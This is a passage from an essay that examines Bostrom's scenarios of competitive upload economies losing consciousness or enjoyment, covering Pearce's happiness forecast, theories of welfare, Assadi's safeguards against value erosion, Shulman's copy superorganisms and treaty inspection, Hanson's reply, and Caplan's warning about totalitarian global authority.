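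These are good reasons to think that pain helps animals survive, but weaker reasons to think that nothing else could do the same job. Engineers could build a robot that reduced the load on a damaged arm until someone repaired it, and that avoided the cause of the damage after one accident. People who think feeling is inseparable from these functions may say that a robot with all of them, in a sufficiently general form, would be in pain. Those who disagree will say that the robot could do all this without feeling pain.

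Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, proposes that consciousness lets an individual change its inbuilt behaviour within its lifetime, whereas natural selection would need many generations. This ability would be an enormous advantage to an animal, but it would matter less to a module that its owner could quickly rewrite.

*Pondering “consciousness”— but begging the question of sentience* (2025) criticises the whole theme issue on similar grounds, arguing that the contributors describe what organisms can do and which brain processes go with feeling, but don't explain why an organism should feel anything while doing these things. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) defends one exception, the function of feeling good or bad. According to the paper, vision can operate unconsciously, but it is doubtful that this function could ever go on "in the dark",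 and other mental functions become conscious only when they serve it.

Even if the rest of the mind is conscious only because of good and bad feelings, the outsourcers could still lose consciousness. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain may not be the most effective way to motivate a complex artificial agent. An advanced agent might instead represent its goals explicitly, as a *utility function* that assigns a number to each possible outcome. An engineer who replaced good and bad feelings with a utility function would then remove the rest of the mind's consciousness too.

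*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes *epiphenomenalism*, the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity and has no effects of its own. If this view is correct, selection could neither favour nor oppose consciousness directly. Consciousness would last as long as the brain processes that produce it, and disappear if a more efficient process replaced them. Evidence that consciousness evolved is therefore not enough to show that competition will preserve it.

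Some kinds of consciousness might survive while others disappeared. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) argues that each kind may have its own function. Newen and Montemayor distinguish a basic sensitivity to pain and pleasure from focused attention and from reflection on oneself. An efficient worker might keep the first two, which prevent damage and mistakes, and lose the capacity to reflect on whether its life was good. This could be worse than a world without consciousness if the surviving feelings were mostly unpleasant warnings.

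*How to Live in the Moment* reports that leading researchers disagree about what consciousness is, which parts of the brain it needs and what it does. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) describes a "measurement problem", the difficulty of gathering evidence about consciousness across species without an uncontroversial way to detect it. A society of uploads would face the same problem. If modifying a mind removed its feelings but left its speech intact, it would still say "Ouch!" and tell its friends that nothing had changed.

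The recent work makes it more plausible that consciousness is useful to animals, but it gives much less reason to expect that minds designed for commercial work, by engineers who can try any design, will also need consciousness. Bostrom's first scenario remains possible, and nobody can say how likely it is.

### Would maximally efficient work be fun?

If the workers stay conscious, how they feel matters a great deal. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the mood of human workers today indicates which moods profit-seeking owners would choose for uploads.

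Most people rate themselves as fairly happy. In the worldwide surveys he cites, the average answer is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently had various good and bad feelings, the balance comes to about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. People in richer countries are modestly happier. (These questions cover life in general, evenings and holidays included, so they are only a rough guide to how people feel at work.)

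These figures could support two arguments about the future. The first is that human minds tend towards happiness, so uploads would find some satisfaction even in constant work. Bostrom rejects this because the uploads' owners could change that tendency. The second, better argument is that happiness seems to have helped humans in most times, places and occupations, so it may help human-like workers in the future. Bostrom gives this a little weight, but a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the African savannah may not help a modified upload in a virtual office.

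Cheerfulness may even be a disadvantage, since happy workers might use more energy or be prone to fanciful ideas that most employers don't want. Bostrom claims only that we have no compelling reason to rule any of this out, not that it is true. He adds that a future of efficient misery would be bad in itself and would also waste the chance of something better.

He thinks it would be very valuable for somebody to be able to intervene if the world was heading for dystopia, and that it might be desirable to let people escape into oblivion if their lives became permanently worse than death. The first precaution requires someone powerful enough to overrule the owners of capital. The second would probably help the individuals who used it, but competition could make it less and less useful. If some workers never quit, and a tenth of the others do so each generation, those willing to quit will dwindle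 as fast as the music-lovers who multiplied 10% more slowly than their rivals, until hardly anyone uses the option.

Workers who never quit might like their work. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom as saying that artificial workers might be much like slaves and that selection might make them like it. An outsider who saw only that nobody left couldn't tell whether the workers liked their work.

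### Pearce's happier children

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, expects selection to make people much happier. He makes this argument in a 2008 talk, *The Reproductive Revolution*. People tend to return to a roughly constant average mood after good or bad events, and this *hedonic set-point* is partly heritable. Pearce thinks that once parents can choose their children's genes, few will choose ones that predispose a child to depression or anxiety. When he informally asked people how happy, on a ten-point scale, they would make a future child, most chose 8 or 9, and a surprising number chose 10.

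As standards rose, each generation of parents would see what the previous generation considered normal as a problem. If parents chose children half a point happier than themselves, a population that averaged 6 would reach 9 in six generations. This could happen through billions of private decisions, without anyone planning it for the whole world. Pearce's forecast is therefore almost the opposite of Bostrom's scenarios, in which uncoordinated decisions could eliminate enjoyment.

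Pearce argues that blissful people need not be careless or idle, and so need not lose to anxious ones, because a creature needs only to notice that some things are better than others. If its moods ranged from 90 to 100, a drop to 91 could warn it of danger as effectively as agony does now. Similarly, when economists describe an agent as choosing the option with the highest score, adding 100 to every score doesn't change its choices. Selection acts on behaviour, so it would favour neither the happier nor the less happy of two agents that behave the same way, and even a slight preference for happiness among parents or owners could decide between them.

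This seems to be the strongest reason to hope that competition and enjoyment are compatible. Real brains may not work so neatly, and Pearce acknowledges that opiates produce a lazy kind of bliss, but he adds that the happiest people today tend to be highly motivated. However, the same reasoning can justify removing enjoyment. Pearce notes that robots can avoid damage without feeling pain, and suggests that humans might one day leave everything unpleasant to such devices while keeping the feelings that enrich life. If engineers can separate pain from its function, they can presumably do the same with pleasure. Parents would not want to do that to a child, but an employer might do it to save a little energy.

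Parents who don't take part are another problem for Pearce's argument. He admits that teenagers will keep having unplanned babies and that many people will refuse the technology for religious or moral reasons. Suppose that 90% of people choose their children's genes and have two children per couple, while the rest have 2.5. If children follow their parents' practice, the choosers will fall to 49% of the population after ten generations and 9% after twenty. If the two groups' average moods are 9 and 6, the overall average will fall from 8.7 to about 6.3 over those twenty generations. The result would be different if enough of the other group's children adopted the technology, or if happy people wanted more children. Pearce thinks happy children will be more successful, but in rich countries success no longer leads to larger families.

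Pearce's own answer is that old-fashioned reproduction can't continue for long, because people will stop ageing. With few deaths, births will have to become rare or the Earth will fill up. Pearce concludes that society will need central and intrusive control over who has children, which he finds troubling. He considers whether people could instead alter their own desire for children. But if most people did so, any inherited tendency to cheat and reproduce would spread. Although Pearce began with private choices and no global project, competition between lineages leads him to conclude that reproduction needs an authority much like the one Bostrom thinks necessary.

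If such an authority existed, his forecast would be fairly convincing, since happy and intelligent people who rarely created anyone would have little reason to create someone miserable. Without it, the forecast depends on happiness not being a competitive disadvantage. It also assumes that our descendants remain biological. Pearce sees no evidence that ordinary computers can feel anything, and according to HedWeb's foreword to a collection of his essays, his theory of consciousness rules out any non-trivial digital sentience. Pearce himself calls the theory "bizarre". In a world of uploads, the choice of mood would pass from parents, who usually care how their children feel, to owners who want the work done.

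### Contented drudges and theories of welfare

Suppose the owners found that their best workers were delighted with their jobs. Whether All-Work-And-No-Fun would then be a disaster depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups. *Hedonists* say a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. *Desire theorists* say it goes well when people get what they want. *Objective-list theorists* say certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

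| Outcome | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who love endless work | Good | Good, if they want nothing else | Poor, because most of the list is missing |
| Workers who hate it | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Mindless Outsourcers | No welfare | No welfare, if only conscious beings can benefit | Little or no welfare |

Bostrom's list of worthwhile activities, which includes games, dancing and parenting, fits the objective-list view best, but he doesn't insist on that view. He says in a footnote that an outcome in which every worker was constantly well pleased might still be deeply objectionable, and that moral theories disagree about why. He thinks any plausible theory would treat the workers' feelings as one important factor.

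People who favour an objective list can point out that most parents would refuse a drug that would make their child grow up to love data entry and never want a friend, even if they were certain that the child would be happy. A hedonist can answer that the parents are imagining how lonely they would be in the child's place. Bostrom warned against the same mistake in judging the lives of uploads. But parents who fully understood that the child would never feel lonely might still think the drug would deprive the child of something.

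Desire theorists face a different difficulty, because the owners would have chosen what the workers want. If wanting only to work makes endless work a good life, anyone who can edit desires can make almost any life good. Some desire theorists avoid this by counting only desires that a person would keep after informed reflection. That condition gives little protection, because the owners could also edit what the workers would conclude on reflection.

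Even a hedonist could object to a future of contented drudges. If a worker's mood is worth 2 and the same hardware could run someone whose mood was worth 10, four fifths of the possible happiness is missing. That loss might still count as a whimper under Bostrom's definition. However, a hedonist would accept the disappearance of friendship and music if whatever replaced them felt better.

The Mindless Outsourcers scenario is harder to defend. Hedonists will find nothing of value in this economy because it contains no pleasure. Objective-list theorists will find almost nothing on their list there, since friendship seems to need two people who care about each other, and a symphony does nobody any good if nobody consciously hears it. Both theories condemn this scenario even though they disagree about contented drudges, so uncertainty about which theory of welfare is right does little to make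 it less alarming.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) challenges part of this agreement by arguing against the "Consciousness Requirement", the principle that only a conscious being can have welfare. It describes a zombie that has a human body and all the dispositions of an ordinary person, but no consciousness. The zombie has friends and projects, and gets much of what it wants. The paper asks why having friends and satisfied desires should count for nothing in the zombie's case if it makes our lives go well. Giving the zombie a constant feeling of mild pleasure, unrelated to anything it does, hardly seems enough to make worthless friendships valuable.

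They also consider sleep. Someone who wakes to good news might naturally say that their life improved while they slept, so welfare doesn't seem to require consciousness at that moment. A defender of the requirement could reply that welfare requires only the capacity for consciousness, which a sleeper keeps. But then a being that had the capacity and never used it could have a good or bad life without ever experiencing anything, which is close to what the defender wanted to deny. It might be better to require that the being is conscious at some point in its life, which would include the sleeper but exclude the zombie.

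If *AI Wellbeing* is right, the outsourcers' economy may not be worthless, but its value still depends on what the outsourcers are like. The zombie is a persuasive case because it lives like a human being. A module that does nothing but accounts has no friends and appreciates no music, so it would do badly on most objective lists even if consciousness weren't required. A large colony of modules might do better, since it could acquire knowledge and achieve difficult things. The fitness-maximisers would do best under desire theory, because a colony that wants to grow would be better off whenever it grew.

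## Other ways to end the competition, and how a global authority could arise

Bostrom's scenarios all depend on competition continuing, and he holds that only a singleton could end it. Assadi divides the possibilities differently. He lists three safeguards, any one of which could in principle let people choose their future:

- **World government.** A single authority bans practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere people don't want to go.
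- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent powers agree to avoid such practices, and make the agreement hold without anyone above them.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** Territory becomes so easy to defend that each community can ignore what its rivals do.

None of these is certain to succeed. A world government, for example, might choose badly or fail to act. But without any of the three, Assadi doesn't see how people could avoid an evolutionary future.

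An evolutionary future, as Assadi defines it, need not be bad. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term *value erosion* for the existential risk that such a future might pose. Assadi thinks it would pose that risk only if it fell dramatically short of what was possible. He finds such a shortfall plausible because the best futures may be many times better than merely good ones. Fitness and goodness are also different properties, so it would be strange if they always went together.

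### How each safeguard would work

Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly wherever people or their successors lived. It could, for example, assign plots of space to settlers and evict anyone who didn't pay taxes. The colonists most willing to sacrifice everything for speed would then no longer end up with most of the stars.

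Countries might create such a government voluntarily. International bodies now rely on fairly weak rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries develop civilian nuclear power, and withholds that help if it finds that they are trying to build bombs in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If bodies like this gained the power to use force against states that defied them, they would have become a world government. The pressure to create one could also come from a movement nobody expects. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and not foreseen the rise of Islam.

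The alternative is conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% with the Industrial Revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could lift China or the United States from 15% to perhaps 95%. But Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would take relative growth of more than 100-fold.

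Wealth may not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make it very dangerous to attack. Conversely, a nuclear power that learned to block missiles might conquer the world without getting any richer.

Multilateral coordination can work without a government, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom showed in her studies of shared resources. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They needed no police, because the fisher assigned to a spot would notice anyone else using it. A ban on certain kinds of upload would be much harder to enforce this way, because a computer is easier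 to hide than a fishing boat.

Assadi illustrates defensive advantage with the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach the most isolated islands, so the islanders kept their way of life without having to defeat the farmers or negotiate with them.

### How likely an evolutionary future is

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the safeguards, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as

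P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

His paper doesn't put numbers into the formula, so the figures below are illustrations. They are based on the assumption that each safeguard has the same chance of appearing if the earlier ones don't.

| Chance of each safeguard | Lower bound |
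|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 2.7% |
| 78.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

To dismiss the possibility as less than 1% likely, someone therefore has to give each safeguard a chance of nearly 80%. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi put his own lower bound at roughly 10%, which is about the result of giving each safeguard a 54% chance.

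The true probability could be much higher, because a safeguard may appear and then fail. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of appearing, the bound is 12.5%, but it rises to 27.5% if a world government would have a 30% chance of failing to control competition. A world government would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have covered about a thousandth of the billion years or so for which the Earth may remain habitable.

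The chances also depend on one another. If a world can't form a government, its powers may find it hard to agree on anything, which would make coordination less likely. But strong defences would prevent world conquest, so the absence of a world government is also some evidence that defence is strong. If that evidence raised the chance of a defensive advantage from 50% to 70%, the bound would fall to 7.5%.

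The formula's first assumption is weaker. Competition might happen to favour a world that people would have chosen, or it might be too weak to change much before something else did. If the chance of an evolutionary future without the safeguards were only 60%, the 12.5% would fall to 7.5%. Assadi also says the figure should be lower if humanity may die out or lose control to AI first.

A risk can be substantial but hard to reduce. Assadi suspects that value erosion is less tractable than more sudden dangers, because anyone who thinks that competition rather than choice determines history should also doubt that their own choices will prevent the erosion. This reason for modesty is weaker now than it was in the Stone Age, because modern governments, unlike foragers, can at least negotiate.

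### Whether strong defence refutes Bostrom

Bostrom argued that a state which supported eudaemonic life would lose out to states that put everything into growth. But if nobody can take its territory, the state can fall far behind in growth and still support eudaemonic activities such as music. Eudaemonic life would then survive in a world of several independent powers with no singleton. This is a logical counterexample to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could prevent the dystopian outcome.

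Defences protect only what a community already holds, so they are a more limited solution than they seem. On Hear This Idea, Assadi considers a universe where whoever reaches a star keeps it for ever and nobody uses violence. Selection could still favour the people most obsessed with reaching stars. The eudaemonic community would be safe in its own territory while others took the remaining stars. It could act like Shulman's patient colonists, who claim stars first and enjoy them later, but only if its members were willing to wait.

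Each community would also have to control competition among its own members, since strong borders don't stop workaholics at home from multiplying. Its government would have to do locally what Bostrom wants a singleton to do everywhere. The community would need some protection against outside ideas too, because its citizens could admire their richer neighbours and choose to imitate them.

Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. *Colder Wars*, an essay by the writer Gwern that Assadi discusses in the interview, argues that space favours whoever strikes first. A small projectile moving fast enough can wreck a planet, and it can come from any direction. If the victims can't tell who launched it, they can't deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. But defenders might see an approaching fleet from very far away, and Assadi has no firm view on which side would have the advantage.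 The expansion of the universe should eventually put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but that will take tens of billions of years.

He also doubts that people can do much to create a defensive advantage, since it depends on which technologies turn out to be possible. A defensive advantage could let eudaemonic life survive without a singleton, but it isn't much of a plan. Anyone who wants to act now has to consider world government or an agreement between independent powers.

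### Why rational powers fail to agree

Powers often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them. Sometimes their leaders are hot-headed, or don't understand what they are starting, as in 1914. But the political scientist James Fearon, whose work Assadi draws on heavily, explained why even rational leaders may go to war.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each side damage worth 10. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both.

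**Private information** can remove this room for agreement. If the stronger state thinks its chance of winning is 80%, and the weaker one privately puts its chance at 60%, they expect 70 and 50 from a war. These add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. They could correct their estimates by showing each other their weapons, but a state that proves its missiles would survive an attack may have to reveal where they are. A treaty against certain kinds of upload would raise the same problem, since an inspector who could check every computer could also steal the secrets stored on them.

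Technology might allow a state to reveal only what the other side needs to know. Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi also cites, compares this to using a sniffer dog to check whether a bag contains a bomb without opening it. Cryptographers already have *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors would help leaders show that they meant what they said. But technology may also improve deception, and Assadi thinks extreme confidence either way would be a mistake.

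**Commitment problems** can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the weaker state hands over 60 of the 100, and the new territory raises its rival's chance of winning a later war to 75%. The rival could then demand all but 15, because a war would be worth only 15 to the weaker state. Fighting now is worth 30, so the weaker state will fight unless its rival can commit to not asking for more. Agreements to support eudaemonic life face a similar danger. A state that secretly puts its music budget into growth may eventually become too strong for the others to punish.

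States could deposit money that they would lose if they broke an agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties. After the Iranian revolution, the United States and Iran set up a joint commission that paid claims out of frozen Iranian assets, and Assadi recalls that it processed more than 90% of the claims. But a deposit deters a state from cheating only if it is worth more than the state could gain by cheating. A state that expected to win control of most of the world's resources might be willing to lose any deposit it could afford.

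Rivals could also build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement whatever their makers later want, but they would have to be sure that nobody had sabotaged the design. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked programmers to write code that appeared to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead but would secretly accept fakes. The winning program changed how much data it analysed during a real inspection, so an object with very little fissile material would pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it kept.

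Some futurists expect advanced AIs to solve both problems by reading one another's code and rewriting their own so that they can't break a promise. Assadi isn't convinced, because AIs that resemble today's may find their own code about as hard to understand and edit as we find our brains.

Agreement might become easier if people were richer. A person with $1,000 may risk a fight for another $1,000, but someone with a billion dollars gains little from a second billion and has a comfortable life to lose. Assadi notes that this depends on human psychology, which could change. The argument would apply least to the agents a treaty most needs to restrain, since a fitness-maximiser could make as many copies of itself with the second billion as with the first.

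People's moral views might also converge. Many political disputes depend on facts, such as how a tax affects employment, and better research could settle some of them. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover those too. However, agents that cared only about their own growth could accept every fact about ethics and still not be motivated to act on any of them.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

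Assadi admits in a footnote that the line between strong coordination and world government may be fuzzy. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789), and a similar worldwide confederation would be equally hard to classify.

Bostrom's definition gives a clearer test. A singleton must control matters such as taxes and territory and be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The international agreement to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, falls far short of this because it restrained nearly every country on only one subject.

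A treaty to protect eudaemonic life would have to go much further. Its members would have to decide who may make copies, how to divide resources in space and how much support eudaemonic agents should get. They would also have to revise the rules as new kinds of mind appeared and prevent anyone from leaving. A treaty that did all this reliably would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, so its success would not refute his argument.

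A narrower treaty, in which every power agreed only to limit copying, might be an alternative. Average incomes could then stay well above subsistence, and music-lovers could survive despite being a little inefficient. Such a treaty wouldn't cover the race for unclaimed stars or the slow drift of values. Whether it would be enough depends on how much of the danger comes from overpopulation, which Bostrom doesn't try to estimate.

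The distinction also matters to people who fear an oppressive world government, because members of a confederation can keep the means to resist it. Assadi thinks promoting coordination is a more robust way to reduce the risk of an evolutionary future than promoting world government, partly because better coordination would also make war less likely.

### Copies that accept deletion

Competition might itself produce agents unusually good at keeping treaties. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that uploads would face pressure to form superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to die for shared aims.

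The pressure comes mostly from what an employer can do with workers who don't mind deletion. People work much better at some times than at others, and not at all when they sleep. A superorganism could save a copy of its best worker at her freshest, start a new copy from that file for each short task, and delete that copy when the task was done to free the hardware for another. Suppose an ordinary upload works eight hours a day at 60% of its best level. That equals 4.8 hours of peak work, while fresh copies running round the clock on the same hardware would provide 24, five times as much. Shulman expects a severalfold gain for any task that takes less than about an hour.

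He thinks the gains from experiments could be even more important, because they would accumulate. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of the same person, keep the ones that learned most, and delete the rest. It could also alter the copies' software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Uploads that insisted on staying alive would make these experiments far too expensive.

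Some people might accept these terms from the start. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The case differs slightly, because a deleted upload would have to identify with a sibling copy rather than its own successor. But Shulman adds that an upload might accept deletion even if it didn't think it would survive through its copies. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, if other copies could carry on her projects.

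In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else. A country could ban them, but the ban would slow its economy and leave the country vulnerable to others that allowed them.

A country of superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster. To a superorganism, the loss would be much like the deletions it carried out every day, since it could use the spoils to build new hardware and fill it with copies.

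Shared values could make these groups easier to govern. Ordinary officials can change their minds or take bribes, but a superorganism could test one loyal copy exhaustively, staff its whole army and police with duplicates, and replace each duplicate from the saved file before its views drifted. There could be one official for each of the other residents. Shulman recognises that the same staff could enforce a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent tyranny.

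He then explains how two superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would check every citizen in both territories for violations. The teams would run inside a program that both sides could examine for tampering, and each inspector would have its own means of raising the alarm. Inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. The program would regularly return them to their saved state so that they forgot everything else they had seen.

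This would deal with both obstacles to agreement. A state could let the inspectors see its military secrets because they couldn't carry the secrets home, and it could trust the other side's promises because its own loyal copies would be watching. If more superorganisms joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton. Shulman thinks they would probably want this, since each would otherwise have to keep making risky changes to its own minds to stay competitive.

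However, the inspectors would need to find every computer, and one hidden site might be enough to start a rival population. Shulman also warns that by the time superorganisms formed a singleton, competition might already have given them values that humans would regard as a complete loss. He therefore suggests choosing and training the first uploads carefully, while people can still influence what the uploads' descendants will care about.

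### Hanson's doubts about shared values

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that copies with the same values would cooperate more easily, but thinks Shulman underestimates what it takes to keep their values the same.

Shulman, as Hanson reads him, imagines values as a small file that every part of a large mind can share using almost no resources. But Hanson thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. Copies that do different jobs adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change along with their skills. Finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of resources.

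A superorganism could avoid drift by letting copies live only briefly, as Shulman suggests, but it would then lose much of what they learned. If one copy spends five years learning to design bridges and another spends five years learning to treat burns, there may be no way to merge what they know into one mind. A clan that wants a single master copy has to pick a generalist, who may be much worse at both jobs than the specialists. Hanson also expects extreme loyalty to have a drawback. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted humans to work in loyal teams, so pushing minds further in that direction may make them less agile.

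Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of Shulman's gains with less effort. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its own expenses. This would select somewhat for uploads who accept such terms peacefully, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to a clan. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, and once a court exists, applying the same rules among copies of one person takes little extra effort.

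He concludes that shared values might make organisations somewhat larger, but he gives no reason to expect one that spans the world. Values already vary less within one brain than within a family, and less within a firm than within a nation.

Hanson's reply works well against the idea that a single superorganism would grow until it included everyone. It is weaker against the proposal for joint inspection, because the two sides would not need to share values, and each would only need to trust its own inspectors. Contracts between independent powers can't replace joint inspection, because no court would have authority over them.

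The lost learning he describes does cause trouble for the inspectors. If a program keeps returning them to a saved state, they can't learn from the tricks they uncover, while evaders get better every year. The parties could agree to train new inspectors from time to time, but each side would have to check again that the new ones were loyal and that nobody had tampered with the program.

### Whether history points towards unity

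Some writers think political unity will come regardless of what happens with uploads, because organisations have been growing for as long as life has existed. Single cells joined into bodies, some animals formed societies, and human foraging bands gave way to farming settlements, then to empires and modern states. Assadi cites Robert Wright's *Nonzero* for the human part of this pattern. A world government would be the obvious next step, but Assadi points out that there has never been one and that all of history has involved many competing groups.

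In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a 2025 working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler argued that several leading theories of international relations predict some form of global governance.

- Some realists, who think states care most about security, concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons would force states to accept a common power. Daniel Deudney prefers a federal system in which several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use such weapons.
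- Alexander Wendt expects a world state because people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, and only a world state could guarantee that recognition. He guesses that it will take about 200 years.
- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind states so closely that war becomes practically impossible. Between 1972 and 2022, world trade rose from about 25% of global output to about 63%.

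The realist John Mearsheimer disagrees. He argues that powerful states use international institutions to pursue their own interests, and that oceans make it too hard for any one state to dominate the world. Jebari and Adler answer that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and long-range drones have made oceans less of a barrier. They don't discuss his point about institutions in detail.

Closer ties can also weaken. Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a global elite, which could become a kind of world government. On Hear This Idea, Assadi was doubtful because Europe's ruling families were also closely connected just before the First World War. The British king and the German emperor were first cousins, yet their countries went to war.

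Even if Jebari and Adler are right, their system might not stop dystopian evolution. They are concerned with human extinction, which a close union of peaceful, trading states may prevent as well as a world state would. But Bostrom's modules and tireless workers win by selling cheaper labour, not by fighting, and a peaceful world with open markets could help them spread. If one government taxed outsourcing, the business would move abroad, and a treaty against war would not bring it back.

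The historical pattern also needs an explanation before anyone can project it forward. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex organisms would have become more complex over time even if selection didn't favour complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only spread towards greater complexity. The largest groups may have grown larger for the same reason.

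Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, argues that selection does favour larger groups. Groups can divide work and command more resources than individuals, but cheats who take the benefits without contributing usually spread and ruin the group. Stewart thinks evolution has repeatedly solved this through "management", meaning anything that rewards cooperation and suppresses cheating, such as a government that punishes theft. In insect colonies, management consists of inherited tendencies that every member carries, so no insect has to be in charge.

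Yet Stewart argues that humanity will become more integrated only if people intend it and act to bring it about. He doesn't expect selection to produce this last step.

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, are more pessimistic. They describe a ratchet in which groups with better ways of exploiting their environment grow, spread and develop still better ones. They estimate that human groups have grown by a factor of about a hundred million over human evolution. They conclude that the same process will work against global solutions to environmental problems, even though it might seem to lead to a single global society.

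Selection among groups needs multiple groups, so that those with useful customs can spread at the expense of the rest. Farming societies became larger and better organised partly because they competed with one another. A society that includes everyone has no rivals, so selection can't favour global institutions in the way it favoured national armies. Waring and colleagues estimate that humans lack the population structure needed to evolve global customs. Meanwhile, selection still favours the groups that take the most from a finite planet.

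*Evolution Led Humans into a Trap* (Nautilus, 2024) calls its own view "a bleak reading" of what is possible. If that reading is right, the past growth of states gives no reason to expect competition to end by itself, which supports Bostrom's view that ending it would take deliberate effort. The reading also suggests that such an effort would have to overcome the habits that made existing states successful.

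People can still create institutions that selection would not. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024), published in the same journal issue, points out that politicians and diplomats change policy to prevent blind selection from determining the outcome. Waring himself finds some hope in the agreement on CFCs and the moratorium on whaling, according to the news article *Evolutionary crossroads*.

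Both agreements came after the damage had begun. Waring and colleagues expect this, because societies usually learn to exploit a resource, and grow larger by using it, before they learn to manage it. Whaling ships came long before limits on whaling. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. That thirteen-year delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but an economy of uploads that doubled every month would double 156 times in that time if nothing stopped it. An agreement to limit copying would probably have to be in place before the copying began.

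## Whether a permanent global authority would be the greater danger

An authority that could stop people copying themselves anywhere could also permanently decide who may have descendants. If it used that power badly, no outside power could defeat it or take in the people who fled. Bostrom is concerned about the harm uncontrolled evolution might do, but his critics worry that control might go wrong and nobody could ever correct it.

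### How totalitarian states came to an end

Caplan made the case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and he cites estimates of 65 million killed by Maoist China, 25 million by the Nazis and 20 million by the Soviets. He argues that the rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. People don't want to change that much, so the rulers threatened them and made the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale.

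These rulers also took control of the economy, partly to make citizens depend on the state for their livelihood. Under Bostrom's scheme of taxes and subsidies, a music-loving upload might depend on the state for the hardware it runs on. An official who disliked its opinions could end its life by reclassifying it as ineligible for subsidies.

Caplan adds that totalitarian states were bad at seeing disasters coming. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Their subjects were afraid to report bad news, because warning of a disaster came close to dissent. An authority that steers evolution would depend on such reports. If its officials were just as afraid, the discovery that the minds it was subsidising felt nothing might never reach anyone who could act on it.

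The main totalitarian regimes didn't last. As Caplan wrote in a summary on Econlib (2005), Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich survived for less than thirteen years. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

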